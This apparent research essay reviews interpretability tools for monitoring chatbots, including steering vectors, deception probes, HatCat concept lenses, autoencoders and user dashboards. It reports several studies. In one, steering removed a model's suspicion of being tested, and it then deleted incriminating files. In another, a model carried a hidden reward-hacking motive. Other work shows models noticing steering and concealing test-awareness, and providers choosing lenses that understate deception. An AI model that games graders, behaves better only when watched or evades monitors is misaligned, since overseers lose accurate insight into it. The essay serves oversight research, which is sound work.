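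Five of the nine methods started from descriptions of attitudes to risk or of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. The resulting vectors changed questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They changed the model's choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors made from the model's own earlier choices changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors, but had no detectable effect on the questionnaires.

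Vectors made from instructions for the task moved both weakly, and even this effect seems to have depended on wording. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions that corresponded to verbal shortcuts, mostly cues about quantity, these vectors kept only 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour, while vectors made from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent. The character-based vectors came no closer to changing behaviour at higher strengths.

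The study covers only risk-taking, and honesty might be different. The result is still worrying for an honesty slider, because the obvious way to make one is from descriptions of honest and dishonest assistants. Anthropic's persona pipeline also starts from a description, though Anthropic did check the effect on what the model wrote. A customer's obvious check would be to turn the slider up and ask the chatbot whether it is being honest. If honesty works like risk-taking, the chatbot could call itself very honest and still leave out the cheaper fare.

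### Using two vectors at once

Adding two steering vectors does not always produce both traits. Hewitt trained one vector for one task and another for a second task. Each worked alone, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task, which testing each vector separately would not have revealed. Hewitt trained the vectors to have this property, but his note also cites other researchers' difficulties in steering for several concepts at once, which suggests that milder interference occurs without anyone arranging it.

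Kocielnik and colleagues found that adding steering vectors together can work as intended. When they added a vector that moved behaviour to one that moved self-report, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the share of cases in which the models described themselves one way and acted the other rose from 8.5 to 77.4 per cent, and it was between 69 and 89 per cent in every model. So it isn't always reassuring that vectors combine predictably, because this would let a provider make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

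A library of 100 vectors has 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be used at many combinations of strengths. No provider will test them all, so a slider's label can at most be trusted to describe what the slider does when used alone.

### Steering as a test of behaviour

Safety researchers use steering to make models less suspicious that they are being tested, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Prompting works badly for this, since telling the model "this is not a test" could easily make it more suspicious. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance of misconduct, such as deleting evidence. The model said it might be facing a test in over 80 per cent of them, and misbehaved in none.

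Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted fourteen vectors related to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between paired prompts, for example one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Subtracting any of the fourteen made the model's remarks about testing less common. Subtracting some of them also raised the rate of misconduct, to 8 or 9 per cent at most. With most of the vectors, the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 per cent.

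The 8 per cent figure is the highest rate among fourteen vectors, at strengths the researchers tuned by hand to get the largest effects without garbling the text. People often describe it as the model's true rate, but none of the vectors is known to reproduce what the model would do if it believed a scenario was real. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, writes more carefully that the steering would "sometimes" increase the rate.

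To check whether any disturbance of that size would cause misconduct, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen features. None caused misconduct. This is good evidence that the chosen features matter, but the evidence is weaker for the four vectors made from paired prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those vectors to the same length.

Steering vectors have the same validity problem as probes. Anthropic thinks its vectors are unlikely to have mixed awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. Another possibility is that subtracting the "Fake or suspicious content" feature made the model less suspicious of everything, including requests to do wrong. That can't fully explain at least one case, in which the model, with this feature subtracted, trained a system on user data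 marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

In another scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take whatever action was available, or may have damaged its reasoning. If it did damage the model's reasoning, 8 or 9 per cent would be an overestimate.

Results also varied with the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the model remarked on being tested every time before steering, and steering raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero with steering. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that the newer model behaved well partly because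 it suspected a test and partly because it had improved.

The experiment lacks a known right answer. Hua describes a project that could supply one by training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can then check whether steering brings out behaviour they already know is there.

### Whether the model notices

These tests also assume that the model can't tell when someone is altering its activations. If it could, it might treat the alteration as another sign of a test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked what they noticed. The models sometimes reported the change and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The models could also change their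 own activations when told to "think about" a concept, which a model would need to do to game a lens deliberately.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) traces the apparent success of a steered Llama 3.1 8B in answering "Do you detect an injected thought?" to a general shift towards answering yes. This weakens the case for introspection. The side effect also matters to anyone who uses a steering slider, because a chatbot with the same tendency would be more likely to say yes when a customer asks "Is this your cheapest fare?", whatever concept the vector was for.

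Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research in December and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy", finds that other factors account for much of what looks like introspection, and leaves the question open, partly because the models most likely to introspect are closed and outsiders can't examine them this way. Shiller argues that researchers with access should have to show that their models are different, which seems right for a claim about introspection. Someone running a safety test needs to assume instead that the model can notice steering until shown otherwise, because even occasional noticing makes the test unreliable.

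Training can make models much more reliable at noticing that they are being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report steering and tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8 per cent of the added vectors. After training, the best model detected 95.5 per cent and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. None of the seven reported steering when no vector had been added.

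The models' ability to detect steering vectors depended on how the vectors were made. Gemma 2 9B, for example, detected about 90 per cent of those made by methods close to the one used in its training, but only 1 per cent of those made by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Testers who worry about detection could therefore try vectors made by methods unlike the one used in training, provided that those vectors still steer the model.

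Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training. This was partly because strong steering often reduced the untrained models to gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. But the training had rewarded the models only for reporting steering, not for resisting it. If a model noticed steering and behaved better because of it, a test like Anthropic's would underestimate misconduct. Researchers count a model's remarks about testing, but these might not reveal the problem, since a model can notice something without mentioning it.

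## What a default concept set leaves out and builds in

A panel misses any concept that has no lens, just as a count of a model's remarks about testing misses suspicion the model doesn't voice. When the travel chatbot pressures customers with accurate statements, the panel shows "Deception: low", the same reading it would show if the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

Coverage describes the size of this gap. Give each way the chatbot could go wrong a weight w for how much it matters, and let c be 1 if the panel has a lens for it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

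coverage = (sum of w × c) / (sum of w)

Calculating a panel's coverage requires first deciding how much each behaviour matters. Suppose misleading customers about prices has a weight of 4, sales pressure 3, leaking personal details 2 and rudeness 1. A panel with only a deception lens has a coverage of 4/10, or 40 per cent. Adding a thousand lenses for kinds of luggage would leave it at 40 per cent, while adding one for sales pressure would raise it to 70. If a data protection officer gave leaks a weight of 6 instead, the deception lens alone would cover 4/14, or 29 per cent.

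A very accurate lens can't make up for low coverage. If 40 of every 100 bad conversations involve deception and the deception lens catches 90 per cent of those, the panel shows no problem in the other 64, and a perfect lens would only reduce that number to 60.

### Inside HatCat's concept pack

One remedy is to have lenses for nearly everything. *Anomalous Concept Detection for Detecting Hidden Cognition*, a LessWrong post, gives a good argument for this. If an AI is using concepts related to bioweapons while booking a holiday, something is probably wrong, whatever its replies look like. A travel company wouldn't think to request a bioweapons lens, so only a very broad set would catch this. The post's other example, "viruses", is less convincing because a holiday booking can easily involve vaccination rules.

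HatCat has tried to build such a set. Its concept pack *sumo-wordnet-v4* arranges 7,269 concepts in a pyramid with five levels of generality, with 5 concepts at the top and 56, 1,037, 2,069 and 4,102 at the levels below. The structure comes from the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a formal catalogue of concepts used with automated theorem provers. The pack links it to WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning.

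Neither source was designed for monitoring chatbots. More than half of the pack's 7,269 concepts are concrete instances in the bottom layer, so the total gives little idea of how well the pack covers misconduct. English also influences which concepts get their own entry, and the examples used to train a lens can be culturally specific. An indirect refusal is ordinary politeness in some cultures and evasion in others, so a "deception" lens trained on one culture's examples would need testing in other cultures.

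Arranging the concepts in a pyramid also involves choices. The top five are minds and agents, created things, the physical world, living things, and information, and an AI system could go under at least two of these. The pack's documentation mentions "hierarchical lens loading". If this means the software loads a specific lens only when the broader concept above it is active, it may never check a misplaced concept.

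HatCat added nine concepts of its own for AI safety. Three concern personas, including "SafetyMaskPersona", which the documentation describes as "compliance-focused personas", and "FalsePersonaState", which covers personas that mask true beliefs. Three concern suppressed self-awareness, including "LockedInSilenceState". The other three are "PropheticCognition", "MessianicExpectation" and "EmergentGodhead", which covers beliefs focused on the singularity.

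These names imply that a model has true beliefs and some kind of self, and that its obedience may be a mask. That theory might be correct, but the lenses don't test it. Suppose the travel chatbot politely refuses to reveal another customer's booking. Because the chatbot is complying with its rules, a lens that works as documented could well give a high reading. Anyone who saw that reading labeled "SafetyMaskPersona" would suspect that the politeness was hiding something, but nobody would worry if the same reading were labeled "Rule-following". A project with these concerns has good reason to build lenses for them, but a company that installs the pack as a default may adopt the theory without noticing.

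### How HatCat makes its lenses

*The little model under the hat*, HatCat's home page, says that the process starts from these lists and lets the model "define each concept in its own words". The Othello experiment gives a good reason to do this, since its classifiers became accurate only when the researchers adopted the concept that the model used.

However, a model that writes these examples also helps build the instrument used to monitor it. If a model has learned that keeping quiet about a cheaper fare is normal salesmanship, its examples of deception will probably include no such cases, and a lens trained on them may give a low reading when the chatbot does it. The emotion stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used have the same weakness, although people did read a sample of them.

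HatCat's *lens-gemma-3-4b-first-light-v1* contains 7,947 lenses for one of Google's small open models, made from another of the project's concept packs. Each lens is a small neural network that outputs the probability that its concept is active. Unlike a difference of means, a lens can learn patterns that don't lie along a single direction. It can also more easily learn quirks of its training examples, and it has only 50 positive and 50 negative examples.

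The project tests each lens on 20 more positive examples and 20 more negative ones, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A lens that gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of texts still has a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of passing all 20 negatives. With 7,947 lenses, even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 79 false alarms for every token the model reads or writes. No customer could use such a panel, so somebody would have to choose which few readings to display, and the long list was supposed to avoid that choice.

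HatCat advertises on its home page that it can monitor about 8,000 concepts with a delay of under 25 milliseconds and less than a gigabyte of memory. It also advertises "94% suppression" without naming the concept, model or test behind the figure, and it is unclear whether the figure refers to readings or behaviour.

HatCat also has its own definition of deception, which is a large disagreement between the concepts it finds in the activations and those it finds in the written text. A chatbot that stays courteous with an abusive customer might show such a disagreement without deceiving anyone. But when the travel chatbot lies that there is no cheaper fare, its activations and its text are presumably both about cheap fares, so HatCat could find close agreement and miss the lie.

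### Concepts missing from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't start from a list of concepts, but they often lack the one a user wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured this for images in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on activations from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. They used software to match each feature to the nearest concept on a given list, then counted how many listed concepts had at least one feature.

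The autoencoder covered 96.3 per cent of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts. It covered 72.8 and 55.3 per cent of two longer lists related to ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on, and only 28 per cent of 20,000 common English words. The last result is partly unfair, because a word like "therefore" can't be pictured and near-synonyms compete for the same feature. These problems apply much less to the ImageNet lists. A provider could truthfully advertise the same autoencoder as covering 96 per cent of concepts or 28 per cent, depending on the list it picked.

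Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each feature on how well it matched a human concept and how reliably it steered a model's output towards that concept. About 39 per cent of the features were above average on the first score, 44 per cent on the second, and 19 per cent on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17 per cent would have been above average on both. So a feature that matches a human concept well is only slightly more likely than others to steer the model reliably.

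They addressed this by deleting the least useful features and training new ones for concepts that users specify. This raised interpretability by 32.1 per cent and steerability by 14.5 per cent on average, but it again requires someone to write a list of concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which grade answers during training, share 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. It had then learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

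A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for a model's individual quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for the idea that connected them, which was exploiting known errors in the model's graders. Someone who relied on the autoencoder would have seen the chocolate quirk, which looks harmless, but not the reason for it.

### The same concepts in another model

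HatCat describes its concepts as "standardized and translatable". A list of words is easy to carry from one model to another, but it is harder to establish whether the lenses trained from it mean the same thing in each model. Early research on sparse autoencoders was encouraging, since the features found in one model largely recurred in others.

Anthropic's emotion vectors offer a more direct test, because several people have rebuilt them for other models from the same 171 emotions. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, rebuilt them for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed the main findings. For example, the vectors detected emotions that a text only implied. They also responded when only a number in the user's message changed, a check Anthropic had devised to rule out surface cues. *Gemotions* repeated the procedure for Google's Gemma4-31B with 171,000 stories.

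Another replication, on Llama 3.3 70B, mostly agreed with Anthropic's results but found one important difference. It compared the emotion in the user's message with the emotion reading at the start of the assistant's reply. The two were nearly independent in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a correlation of 0.11, but in Llama the correlation was 0.63. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two have in common, about 1 per cent for Sonnet and 40 per cent for Llama.

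The difference could come from the models or from how each team made its vectors, but the cause hardly matters to someone reading a panel. If the travel company switched from Sonnet to Llama and kept a reading called "Assistant's mood", that reading would largely measure the customer's mood. This would happen even if each set of vectors passed its own tests.

Two versions of one model can also differ. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public demonstration of a kind of lens explained below, hides lenses fitted to base models, on the grounds that using them on the chat version would invalidate them. HatCat trained its Gemma lenses on the base version, so a company that used them on the chat version should retest them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tools seem to transfer well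 between versions of a model, but say they didn't study this carefully.

Human words may also poorly describe some of what models represent. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a LessWrong post, argues that a model's internal "emotions" sometimes serve purposes with no clear human equivalent, such as cheating to get a high score. If this hypothesis is right, no list of 171 human emotions will be complete, however many people check the stories.

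### Reading activations without a preset list

Some newer tools describe an activation without any list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one called a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

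FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and using the text reduces it to 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

These tools have found things that nobody would have thought to list. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. AI agents acting as auditors also identified the hidden motive using a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the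 model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help them.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The error rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable on general themes than on details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that did not.

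The builders' choices also affect what the tool describes. Without preparatory training, the two copies can drift into garbled text that still rebuilds activations well, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a model would be thinking as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases", since the tool now depends on another model's selection of what to mention instead of a concept list.

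The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the hidden motive, an autoencoder trained just before the middle brought up reward models, but one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their emotion readings at about two-thirds depth, which works for emotions but evidently not for every concept.

Researchers still have to define a concept if they want to measure how often it appears. To count how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI grader decide which descriptions counted as suspicion. They found it hard to distinguish a description of a test from a description of a task that merely looks like a test. The grader agreed with people on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

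By this measure, the model showed suspicion in more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 it never expressed any in its text. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each conversation. Suspicion can therefore be missed because the relevant tokens weren't sampled, as well as because the concept has no lens.

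The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is simpler. It estimates what an activation is disposed to make the model say. For each layer, researchers measure how small changes in the activation alter the model's final layer, and average this over a large amount of text to get a table of numbers J. Multiplying an activation h by J gives an estimate of its contribution at the final layer, and the model's own last step turns that into a ranked list of tokens:

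readout = top tokens for J × h

The lens's list of concepts is therefore the model's vocabulary, which is far larger than most concept sets. But sales pressure has no single token, so a reader would have to guess it from words like "hurry" and "now". The lens also leaves out much of what the model does. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, describes an experiment in which a model seemed to have two routes for using the fact that a text was in Spanish. One supported automatic language processing, and the other let the model report the fact and reason with it. Intervening on what the lens finds disrupted only the second. The lens might therefore miss sales pressure that a chatbot applies automatically, without representing it as something it is about to put into words.

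*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* praises the lens because using it after training takes very little compute, but notes that it shows which variables a model holds and little about how the model computes them.

The original version was also noisy because it gave every position in the text equal weight, although some positions contribute mostly noise, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations into clusters and calculates a separate J for each. It then combines these using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out tokens they consider spurious. They report that it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Somebody still has to decide which tokens are spurious, and a token that is noise in most conversations could be informative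 in a few.

The most direct approach is to read single neurons, the individual computing units in a model. This needs no extra training and no list of concepts, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to fix this by splitting a neuron's responses into separate meanings, grouping them, and revising each description after checking it against the neuron's activity. The resulting descriptions match the activity much better than those written in one pass, but researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the meanings.

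### Why a shared default is still useful

All of these methods build in someone's choices, so doing so is a poor reason to reject a default set. A shared set also makes comparisons possible. The people who tested Llama found the difference between 0.11 and 0.63 because they used the same 171 emotions as Anthropic. If each team had picked its own words, nobody could have told whether the models or the vocabulary caused the difference. A regulator who wants to compare two travel companies' chatbots would need a shared set for the same reason.

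Compute is another reason. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The tool then writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, so it can run all the time. Most companies will want ready-made lenses that take little compute, and will use the slower tools only when something looks odd.

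Defaults also attract people who look for faults. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced in November 2026 that the platform had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Those explanations could cover at most 15 per cent of the neurons, but no single company would have written that many. In January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) invited readers to attack a new Anthropic method for stopping a model from drifting into harmful behaviour.

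The Jacobian lens has already benefited from this kind of attention. Neuronpedia added it in July 2026. By October, an outside version called the R-lens had changed how researchers calculate J, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey had included that change in the J++ lens and released their code. A travel company that trains a private "deception" lens gets no such help, even if its lens suits fares better than anything in the public collection.

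## How a provider's choice of lenses can mislead users

A company with private lenses can also choose which ones to tell the public about. Suppose the travel company has trained five "deception" lenses and runs them on the same 1,000 answers. They flag 2, 4, 5, 9 and 14 per cent. The company publishes only the lowest result: "Our deception monitor flagged 2 per cent of answers." That is accurate, and anyone who reran the lens would get the same figure, but customers have no reason to suspect that another lens flagged seven times as many answers.

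The argument behind the example has five premises:

1. More than one defensible lens exists for a concept such as deception.
2. Defensible lenses give different readings on the same answers.
3. The provider chooses which readings to show.
4. The provider gains more from some readings than from others.
5. The user cannot check the choice.

If all five hold and users treat the published reading as the only one, it can mislead them even though every number shown is accurate. A customer who knew about the other four lenses wouldn't be very impressed by the 2 per cent figure.

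A company chooses what goes on its own panel, and customers of a closed chatbot have no access to its activations. The company also gains from some readings, though not always from low ones, since a firm that sells monitoring software would prefer a lens that detects a lot. These premises need little evidence, but the other two do need it, namely that more than one lens is defensible and that the defensible lenses disagree.

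### How far defensible lenses disagree

Lenses with very different readings can all be reasonable. Suppose a careful audit finds that 60 of the 1,000 answers, or 6 per cent, are deceptive. The 2 per cent lens flagged 20 answers, 18 of them deceptive, so it missed 42 deceptive answers. The 14 per cent lens flagged 140, 54 of them deceptive, so it missed only 6 but raised 86 false alarms. Neither reading is close to the true rate, but a manager could defend using the first lens to avoid pestering customers or the second to avoid misleading them.

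In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter in a language model by training 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and varied the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, and none of the other choices accounted for more than 3 per cent. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71 per cent.

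They also wrote instructions for sixteen specific kinds of deception, such as white lies, evasion and concealment. Across ten test collections, a probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. Picking the best of the sixteen for each collection, after seeing the results, raised the average to 0.797. A provider could run the same search for the lens that detects the least deception. The differences between probes aren't mostly luck. The probe that scored best on one half of a collection also scored best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance. So a lens that makes a chatbot look more honest than it is in the provider's trials may well keep doing so afterwards.

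In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If they are right, it could also flag the travel chatbot for admitting that a cheaper fare exists.

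Some evidence suggests that the provider's choice of lenses may matter less. *Rift* reports that probes trained on lies told in role-play also detect lies told in a bluffing game, and vice versa, with an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family. A probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. If deception has much the same direction everywhere, competent builders should end up with similar lenses. But those lies may have shared an answer template, as *Rift* acknowledges for its tests across subjects. Even if two lenses rank answers identically, one can flag 2 per cent of them and the other 14 per cent because their thresholds differ.

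Natarajan and colleagues' own probes partly agreed with one another. In one group of six, which included the white lie and evasion probes, scores had an average correlation of about 0.85. In another group of six, the average was about 0.53, so two probes typically shared only 28 per cent of their variation. This second group included the probes for overt lies, concealment and partial truths, the kinds of deception a travel company should worry about most.

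Providers have a similar choice of steering vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared vectors made from a difference of means with vectors made by principal component analysis. The cosine similarity between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their effects on behaviour were nearly equal. The effects could have been similar because neither vector did much. But if both worked, a provider that used them as lenses could get quite different readings from two vectors that had passed the same behavioural test.

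### What carries over from older explanation tools

Researchers first had this argument about simpler AI systems. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) discusses software that explains a classifier's decision after it is made, for example by listing how much each fact about an applicant contributed to a refused loan. The paper distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may contest it. The bank wants an explanation that is hard to challenge, whereas the developer wants the most informative one.

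Bordt and colleagues identify four things the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the classifier's decision boundary, and the reference data that some methods use for comparison. On a standard set of German credit records, they found more than 100 explanations per person of the form "you would have got the loan if ...". The bank could give any of them without saying anything false.

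A chatbot provider has roughly the same choices. It picks the kind of lens, the layer and threshold, the version of the model, and the examples that define "deception". Bordt and colleagues' claim that a complicated classifier has no single true reason for its decision applies less well here, because whether a cheaper fare existed, and whether the chatbot's instructions listed it, are matters of fact. An outsider with enough labelled cases could therefore show that a deception lens is wrong, which is harder to do with a list of reasons for a refused loan. Labelling lies is difficult but not hopeless, as earlier examples showed.

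This disagreement is well documented for classifiers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the most important words. For a classifier of photographs, two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, ranked regions of the picture very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90. Disagreement therefore depends a good deal on the task, and five deception lenses will not necessarily differ as much as the ones in the example.

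Explanation methods can agree with each other without being accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much the methods disagree about a model. A provider could train a model so that the methods agree, then cite that agreement as evidence that the explanations are accurate.

### Selection without bad intent

The travel company might have published the 2 per cent figure to look good. It might instead have used whichever lens came with the software, or the one with the clearest documentation. Customers get the same wrong impression in each case, but a company that picks a lens for convenience isn't selecting for low readings, and could as easily have ended up with the 14 per cent lens.

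Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners often choose between conflicting explanations out of habit. They showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, with newer papers preferred. Nearly another third were that an explanation matched the person's intuition. Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven followed personal rules, such as ease of implementation, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used some measure of accuracy. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86 per cent, for those with arbitrary rules or no method, represents twelve of these fourteen people.

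Relying on intuition counts as gaming even when nobody intends to deceive, because it favours good-looking readings. Staff who believe their chatbot is honest will find a reading of 2 per cent plausible and suspect a bug behind one of 14 per cent. They may then adjust the high-reading lens until it gives a figure they believe, without checking the low-reading one. Publication can have the same effect if a company reports the lens that worked well and leaves out the other four.

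Selection matters more the more lenses there are to select from. Suppose each lens is equally likely to read above or below the true rate, and their errors are independent. The chance that the lowest of n readings is below the true rate is

1 − 0.5ⁿ

If each lens independently has a 50 per cent chance of giving a misleadingly favourable result, a company that tries five has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Real lenses often share training data and so make similar errors, which lowers this chance. Even so, a company that tries twenty lenses and reports one should have to disclose that it tried the other nineteen.

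A company can also switch lenses between versions of its chatbot. If it used the 14 per cent lens last year and the 2 per cent lens this year, it can report that flagged answers fell by 86 per cent even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

### What people do with the readings

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, proposed giving chatbots dashboards like those in cars and ovens. One part would show the model's picture of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or being deceptive. The other would show its picture of the user, such as the user's age or whether the model is judging them negatively. Viégas and Wattenberg expected that choosing which features to display would be the most important design decision, and that some accurate readings would be better left out. For example, a programmer might not enjoy seeing the model's estimate of their skill. They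 said that the proposal was speculative and that they had run no user studies.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard for the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. It uses probes to read the model's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Nineteen people used a plain chatbot, then one with the dashboard, and then one whose dashboard also let them change the readings and see a new answer. They asked for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan.

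The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on the synthetic conversations used for validation, but averaged 78 per cent after six turns with real people. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

The controls exposed behaviour that a travel company's customers would want to know about. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they set its picture of the user to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, changed the same setting, and got an eight-day one. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses.

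Ten participants said that their trust depended on whether the dashboard was right about them. This check is sensible but can mislead. For one man, the dashboard read "female", and the chatbot suggested dresses. The reading was wrong about him, but it correctly showed what the model was assuming, which was the dashboard's purpose. People can at least compare a gender reading with what they know about themselves, but the travel company's customers can't check a deception reading this way because they don't know whether there is a cheaper fare. The participants were mostly students and researchers, nearly all with science or technology backgrounds, and were probably more inclined than most people to experiment with the controls.

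*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports a larger study, run at the MIT Media Lab. Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Then 42 saw a circular chart of trait readings, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and revise it.

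The finding most likely to be repeated is that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, meaning that their predictions disagreed with the lenses' scores. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues took those scores from the chatbots' written instructions, before the chatbots had replied to anything. When they tested the lenses on artificial instructions asking for different levels of each trait, the requested level explained only 34 per cent of the variation in the hallucination score, compared with 73 to 90 per cent for empathy, formality and a few other traits. Some of the people who disagreed with a lens may have been right. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the lenses' scale may have exaggerated the errors.

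The chart's labels are also a provider's choice. The chart labeled the opposite of "sycophantic" as "honest" and the opposite of "hallucinatory" as "truthful". A travel chatbot that brusquely and falsely denies having a cheaper fare isn't flattering anyone, so a chart like this could show it as honest.

People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Yet they revised their instructions about as often as the other group, and their chatbots ended up with similar readings. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But they reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042).

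That difference in trust is weak evidence because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), although these ten overlap. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the study. The study can't show whether the chart improved people's judgement, because they made their trait predictions only before seeing it.

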